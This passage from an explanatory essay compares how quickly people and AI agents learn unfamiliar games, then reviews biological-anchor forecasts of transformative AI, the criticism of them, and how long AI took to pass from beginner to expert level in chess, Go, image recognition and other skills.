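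The best students seemed to explore more. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the top three students varied their actions more than agents did. After a drop in score, their next attempt set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The human figure comes from only 39 drops, so the difference could be due to chance. Students did better than agents at a game about finding recipes for gems, where one agent concluded after a few failures that the more valuable gems were impossible to make. Agents did better when a game required long sequences of steps or exact calculation.

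In half of the games, details such as the menu or the characters change between attempts while the rules stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the details stayed fixed, but by only 2.2 when they changed. Claude Opus 5's rate of improvement fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Some of the weaker agents had remembered which menu position had worked, but not why.

### Whether models fail at new games

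Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that AI still can't play a game it has never seen. Their paper predicts "almost certain failure" for a language model in this situation, as quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, they think reinforcement learning produces specialists in a single game, while planning programs need a fast and accurate simulator. They argue that language models have trained on text, not on sequences of game states and actions.

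The general claim is out of date, because Astra finished nearly all of a set of private ARC-AGI-3 games that it was seeing for the first time. Some of the evidence that people learn games faster is also about a different kind of learner. Popular Science mentions an algorithm that needs four million key presses to finish a game, which matches the reinforcement learning algorithm that Dubey and colleagues tested in 2018.

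Togelius and colleagues have a stronger case for commercial video games. They propose that an AI system should learn any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about as much playing time as a person needs. Many of these games run in real time, take tens of hours and have goals that are hard to state, which makes this test much more demanding than any of those above.

In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about fast games. They built twelve new ones with realistic graphics and tested twelve agents on them. On a three-dimensional obstacle course, the best agent covered an average of 20% of the distance. This low score may reflect poor vision or slow reactions as well as slow learning, and the models predate Astra. Still, a person who has played other games can usually steer a character around obstacles within minutes, so people probably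 remain clearly ahead in games that don't wait for the player.

### How slow training can produce a fast learner

A leading model receives at least 50,000 times as much language in training as a person does by adulthood, yet it can solve a new puzzle game in fewer actions than a person. Training requires so much language because each example adjusts the weights only slightly, whereas a model learning during use can draw conclusions directly from what is in its context.

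Prior knowledge explains much of the speed. Tsividis and colleagues calculate that their language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games with ten kinds of object. If all the descriptions seem equally likely, a learner needs at least 125 yes-or-no answers to identify the correct one. If earlier experience has narrowed them down to a thousand, about 10 answers can be enough.

A model may need trillions of tokens to learn which descriptions are plausible, but it does this once and can then use the result in every new game. People also do much of their learning beforehand. The median attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, but the player had already spent decades learning how objects behave.

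The advantage shrinks when a task is unlike anything in training, because a learner needs more evidence to accept a rule that seemed unlikely at first. Some skills may also need more practice than a model's context can hold, or clearer feedback than the task provides. This may be why AI companies still pay experts to create training data for office work that new employees learn on the job.

### Whether the learning lasts

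Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model keeps nothing from one attempt to the next. The scores of the three models tested fell by an average of 1.6 points, but rose by an average of 11.4 points when the models could read the full record of earlier attempts.

A full record eventually becomes too long, so agents often keep a summary instead. A wrong summary can do harm. In the game about gems, after one combination failed, an agent's instructions for later attempts ruled out many others it had never tried. With the full record, it could have seen how little evidence there was for that rule.

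In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) studied learning that has to survive between sessions. Their agents played chess, small-board Go, the board game Hex and the adventure game NetHack. Every game began with an empty context, and an agent could carry over only what it had saved in files, such as notes, strategies and programs. After each round of practice games, the agent revised these files, and the researchers tested the revised files in new games. In the harder chess condition, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 37.5% to about 73% over 20 rounds. It had written its own chess engine and kept repairing it after specific mistakes, for instance by adding a search for ways out of check.

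The researchers distinguish the level an agent reaches from the cost of reaching it. They define plasticity as the gain in score per $1,000 spent on playing and revising, measured until improvement has nearly levelled off. Across the three board games, Fable 5 reached the highest level, but its plasticity was only 57 points per $1,000, compared with 298 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking depends on the companies' prices and on the task. In NetHack, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell, while that of Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers tested only in that game, roughly tripled.

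These games are familiar, so an agent might have written a good chess engine without playing first. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the value of experience from that of extra computation. They also had no human players for comparison. But the study shows that an agent can keep some of what it learns without any change to its weights, and a company can copy the saved files to other agents at once.

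Agents don't always use the knowledge they save. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna ignored its saved files in about 98% of the decisions where they were relevant, while the agents that improved most ignored theirs in 2 to 6%. In one run, GPT-5.5 repeatedly saved an instruction to load its chess program immediately, but still spent its first steps listing and reading files.

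## Forecasts built on human learning

Some forecasters try to predict when AI will match people across most kinds of work, which a learning curve for one game can't show. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs as it learns, then estimate when developers will be able to afford that much.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which Cotra (2020) wrote while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, contains the most explicit forecast based on human learning. Cotra defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold.

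### The lifetime anchor

Computers work by arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. Because brains work differently, their computing power is estimated as the number of operations per second a computer would need to do the same tasks. Joe Carlsmith made such estimates for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Existing machines were fast enough for the estimates he found most plausible. These machines ranged from a $10,000 processor, at about 10¹⁴ operations per second, to a billion-dollar supercomputer, at 4 × 10¹⁷.

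Cotra used a central figure of 10¹⁵. She assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. The brain's computation over that time is then

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

If the true rate is 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ operations a second, the total is 10²³ or 10²⁵.

The same conversion allows a rough comparison between OpenAI Five's training and a Dota 2 professional's practice. Over 10,000 hours of practice (3.6 × 10⁷ seconds), the professional's brain performs about 3.6 × 10²² operations. OpenAI Five's training took about 6.7 × 10²², less than twice as many, although the system played 39,000 times as many hours. Each hour of play needed far less computation because the system's network was much smaller than a brain. The ratio of the system's computation to the professional's is about 18 with the low figure for the brain and 0.2 with the high figure,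 so the system may have used less computation than the professional.

Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ operations to be enough for transformative AI, because models already needed far more experience than a person gets, and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She also cites a rough comparison in which human technologies tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She therefore set her median estimate at 10²⁷. She then raised it to about 10²⁸, because companies could already have afforded the lowest amounts of computation and none had produced transformative AI. Even then, she gave the lifetime anchor a probability of only 5%.

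### Evolution and slow feedback

As Epoch AI points out, there is no single obvious meaning for the computation that "trained" the human brain. The lifetime anchor leaves out what evolution contributed. The evolution anchor instead counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations a second, and that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time:

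10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

Nuño Sempere argues in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* that this estimate could be too low, because rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings. The estimate could also be far too high. Training the StarCraft system AlphaStar took about 10²³ operations, which is less than one second of evolution by this estimate. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

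Most of Cotra's probability went to estimates between the two anchors. These use the formula

C = F × H × K × P^α

C is the computation needed for training, F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of weights. K × P^α is the number of examples it needs. H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for running a company. Because H multiplies everything else, training takes ten times as much computation when feedback takes ten times as long. H is a different quantity from METR's time horizon.

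Cotra's example was a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumed that F is 10¹¹, P is about 3 × 10⁹, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, and that it takes an hour of play to see how well the model has learned, so H is 3,600 seconds. The formula then gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $200 million at her 2020 prices. If one second of play were enough, the cost would be about $60,000.

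Developers can sometimes shorten the horizon. Parents praise a child for brushing their teeth without waiting years to see the effect, and a human rater can likewise reward a model for a sensible first step. A long problem may also break down into short ones. Cotra didn't know how far such methods would go, so she spread her probability widely:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Probability |
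|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
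| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra then forecast how fast spending would rise, prices would fall and algorithms would improve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her most aggressive assumptions moved the median to 2040 and her most conservative ones moved it to 2090.

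### What happened when models passed the lifetime figure

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts GPT-3's training in 2020 at about 10²³ operations, the bottom of the lifetime range. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, just above the top. Companies rarely publish figures for newer models, but training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If a leading model has 5 trillion weights and trains on 100 trillion tokens, as Patel guesses, it would need 3 × 10²⁷ operations, or 3,000 human lifetimes' worth. The true number could easily be a tenth of that, since many models use only some of their weights for each token.

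Passing the lifetime figure gave models fluent writing and good marks in professional exams, but not the abilities of a 32-year-old. GPT-4's time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five minutes, and it couldn't learn a new job over several months as an employee does. The models of 2026, trained with hundreds or thousands of times that much compute as the lifetime figure, have proved famous conjectures and write most of the code at Anthropic, but the economy isn't growing ten times as fast. Cotra's adjusted figures of 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ therefore look much more reasonable than the raw 10²⁴, though it is too early to know whether models of that size are transformative in her sense.

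### Yudkowsky's objection and Cotra's revisions

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that we can learn almost nothing from such calculations about when AI will arrive. He began with Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky objected that brains and machines use computation too differently for us to infer how much a machine needs from how much a brain uses. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. The computation a machine needs depends on its algorithms, and a new kind of algorithm could change the amount enormously. He expected such a change well before the 2050s.

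Cotra had allowed for some of this. Her anchors span 13 orders of magnitude even after she raised the lowest one, and she assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. She also argued that the evolution anchor was probably sufficient, since machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with far less computation than evolution used. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky based his defence on this point in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but valued the method for setting rough limits on the date.

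The forecast has held up fairly well as a rough upper limit, but its median of 2052 has not, mainly because of the assumption about algorithms. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's assumptions with later data analysed by John Crox. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Combined with growth in computing power, that made effective training computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations in 2020, steady growth would reach the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2041 at the lower rate and about 2031 at the higher rate.

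Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image classifiers, and wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. The biological part of the forecast may have been adequate, but the date also depended on how quickly engineers would improve their methods, and she could not have found the right number for that by looking at how people learn.

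By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She now thought that automating AI research would be transformative enough, and that AI might automate it without learning new skills as efficiently as people do, which made a short effective horizon more plausible. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research by the end of the year with no human involvement, and in March she wrote that 10% still seemed about right. In early December, people were still directing research at the leading companies.

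Yudkowsky was right that AI would progress faster than Cotra's median implied. But the fundamentally new approach he stressed as the reason hasn't appeared. As Astral Codex Ten points out, progress has come largely from more computation and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra's method assumed.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

The research group AI Impacts tested the link between human and machine progress more directly by measuring how long AI took to go from beginner level to that of the best humans.

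| Skill | AI at beginner level | AI at about the best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Recognising images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which starts with a program rated about 800 Elo and ends with Rybka, rated 2902 when Garry Kasparov was rated 2851. The start date for Go is only the latest possible one. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses because early programs seldom played in tournaments. The draughts program Chinook became champion after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer, so it was close to his level but hadn't beaten him. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in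 English draughts* (2020) reports that its sources disagree.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compared AI at image classification with five untrained people, whose median score was 81%, and with an expert who scored 94.9% after practising on a few hundred images. Each had five guesses per image.

At first sight, human training time predicts these results quite well. The games take people years to master, and AI needed decades to cross the range. The image task takes people hours to learn, and AI needed three years. StarCraft also fits, since professionals train for a few years and AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level.

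The relation between human training time and crossing time doesn't give a usable rule. Suppose a chess master trains for ten years and a StarCraft professional for four. Multiplying each by five gives the right crossing time. But if the image expert practised for ten hours, the same rule gives 50 hours instead of three years, which is too short by a factor of about 500. Chess and Go also take people about equally long to master, yet their crossing times may differ by nearly two decades.

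The choice of starting point also matters. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, whereas image classifiers took more than 14 years to match an untrained adult, who has been practising vision since birth. Classifiers then crossed the human range quickly, partly because it runs only from 81% to 95% accuracy. Erdil uses wide variation between people as a sign of early automation, but wide variation also means AI has further to go after reaching the beginner's level.

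Chess programs also did not cross the range of human skill at a steady pace. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a rating of 1631 for the best program on the Swedish rating list in 1984. By these rough figures, programs gained about 31 Elo points a year before 1984 and 58 a year from 1984 to 2006. All these dates describe the progress of the field, whereas AlphaZero, a single system, crossed the whole range in hours.

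### Survey milestones with human amounts of experience

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred machine learning researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared their forecasts with what happened. A few of the milestones limit how much experience the AI may have.

One task in the survey was to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played, about 50,000 in Lee Sedol's case by the survey's estimate. The median forecast was around 2034. No published system appears to have done it yet. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games, 50 times that limit, to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

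Another forecast was for when AI would outperform novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge built in. The median answer was about 2023. It is unclear whether any system has done this, because the usual benchmark allows about two hours of play. In 2021, EfficientZero matched a professional tester on that benchmark, which is harder than beating a novice, but it had six times as much play as the forecast allowed.

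Researchers also expected that by about 2028, AI would be able to play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes' play. In this case, the system could train on other games first. Leading models can now do something similar in turn-based puzzles, but this milestone remains open because agents still did badly on the fast obstacle course in *OmniGameArena*.

Asterisk gives a median forecast of 2036 for decoding an unknown language from something like the Rosetta Stone, and counts the milestone as unmet. Google has since made some progress. In 2024 it gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and other materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. However, a grammar book explains far more than a single bilingual inscription does.

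### Eight skills in hindsight

We can also look back at when AI reached a skilled level in different skills and ask which features of a skill would have predicted the order. "Skilled" means about as good as an ordinary professional, or a competent adult if the skill isn't a profession. Human training excludes learning what most adults can already do.

| Skill | Human training | Verifier | Simulator | Recorded examples | AI at skilled level |
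|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 10,000 hours | yes | exact | many | 1988 |
| Go | about 10,000 hours | yes | exact | many | 2015 |
| Recognising images | about 10 hours | partial | none | many | 2015 |
| Transcribing speech | several weeks | partial | none | many | 2016 |
| Driving | 20 to 50 hours | partial | partial | some | 2020 |
| Programming | several years | yes | exact | many | 2026 |
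| Research mathematics | ten years or more | yes | exact | many | 2026 |
| Folding laundry | a few hours | poor | poor | few | not yet |

The first two dates are when programs beat a chess grandmaster in a tournament and a Go professional in a match. In 2016 a Microsoft system matched professional transcribers on a set of recorded phone calls, and in 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix. The simulator for programming is a computer that runs the code, and for mathematics it is a proof checker. Images and speech have a partial verifier because people have labelled many examples, but nothing can automatically check an answer for a new one.

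If we rank the skills by each column and correlate the ranks with the order of the dates, recorded examples have the highest correlation, at about 0.55, followed by verifiers at 0.32 and simulators at 0.15. Human training has a correlation of −0.26, so skills people learn quickly tended to come slightly later for AI.

These numbers are sensitive to individual tasks. Without laundry, the score for recorded examples falls to 0.21, the score for human training rises to 0.12, and the scores for verifiers and simulators drop just below zero. Chess also inflates the score for recorded examples, because the programs of the 1980s relied mostly on search and hand-written rules. And no column explains why programming and mathematics came nearly 40 years after chess, since all three have a verifier, an exact simulator and plenty of examples. But a chess position has only about 30 legal moves, while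 a program or a proof can continue in countless ways, and AI handled those well only after pretraining on vast amounts of text.

Eight skills are too few to establish a pattern, especially when the person who chose them and filled in the table already knew the dates. Another person might count AI as a skilled programmer from 2025, or replace Go with waiting tables.

The 2016 survey provides a small test of forecasts based on human learning, because its predictions were recorded before the outcomes were known. The median researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and expected AI to take decades to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals. Forecasts based on how long people take to learn these skills would have put them in the same order. AI was proving famous conjectures by 2026, when robots were still failing at many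 household jobs.
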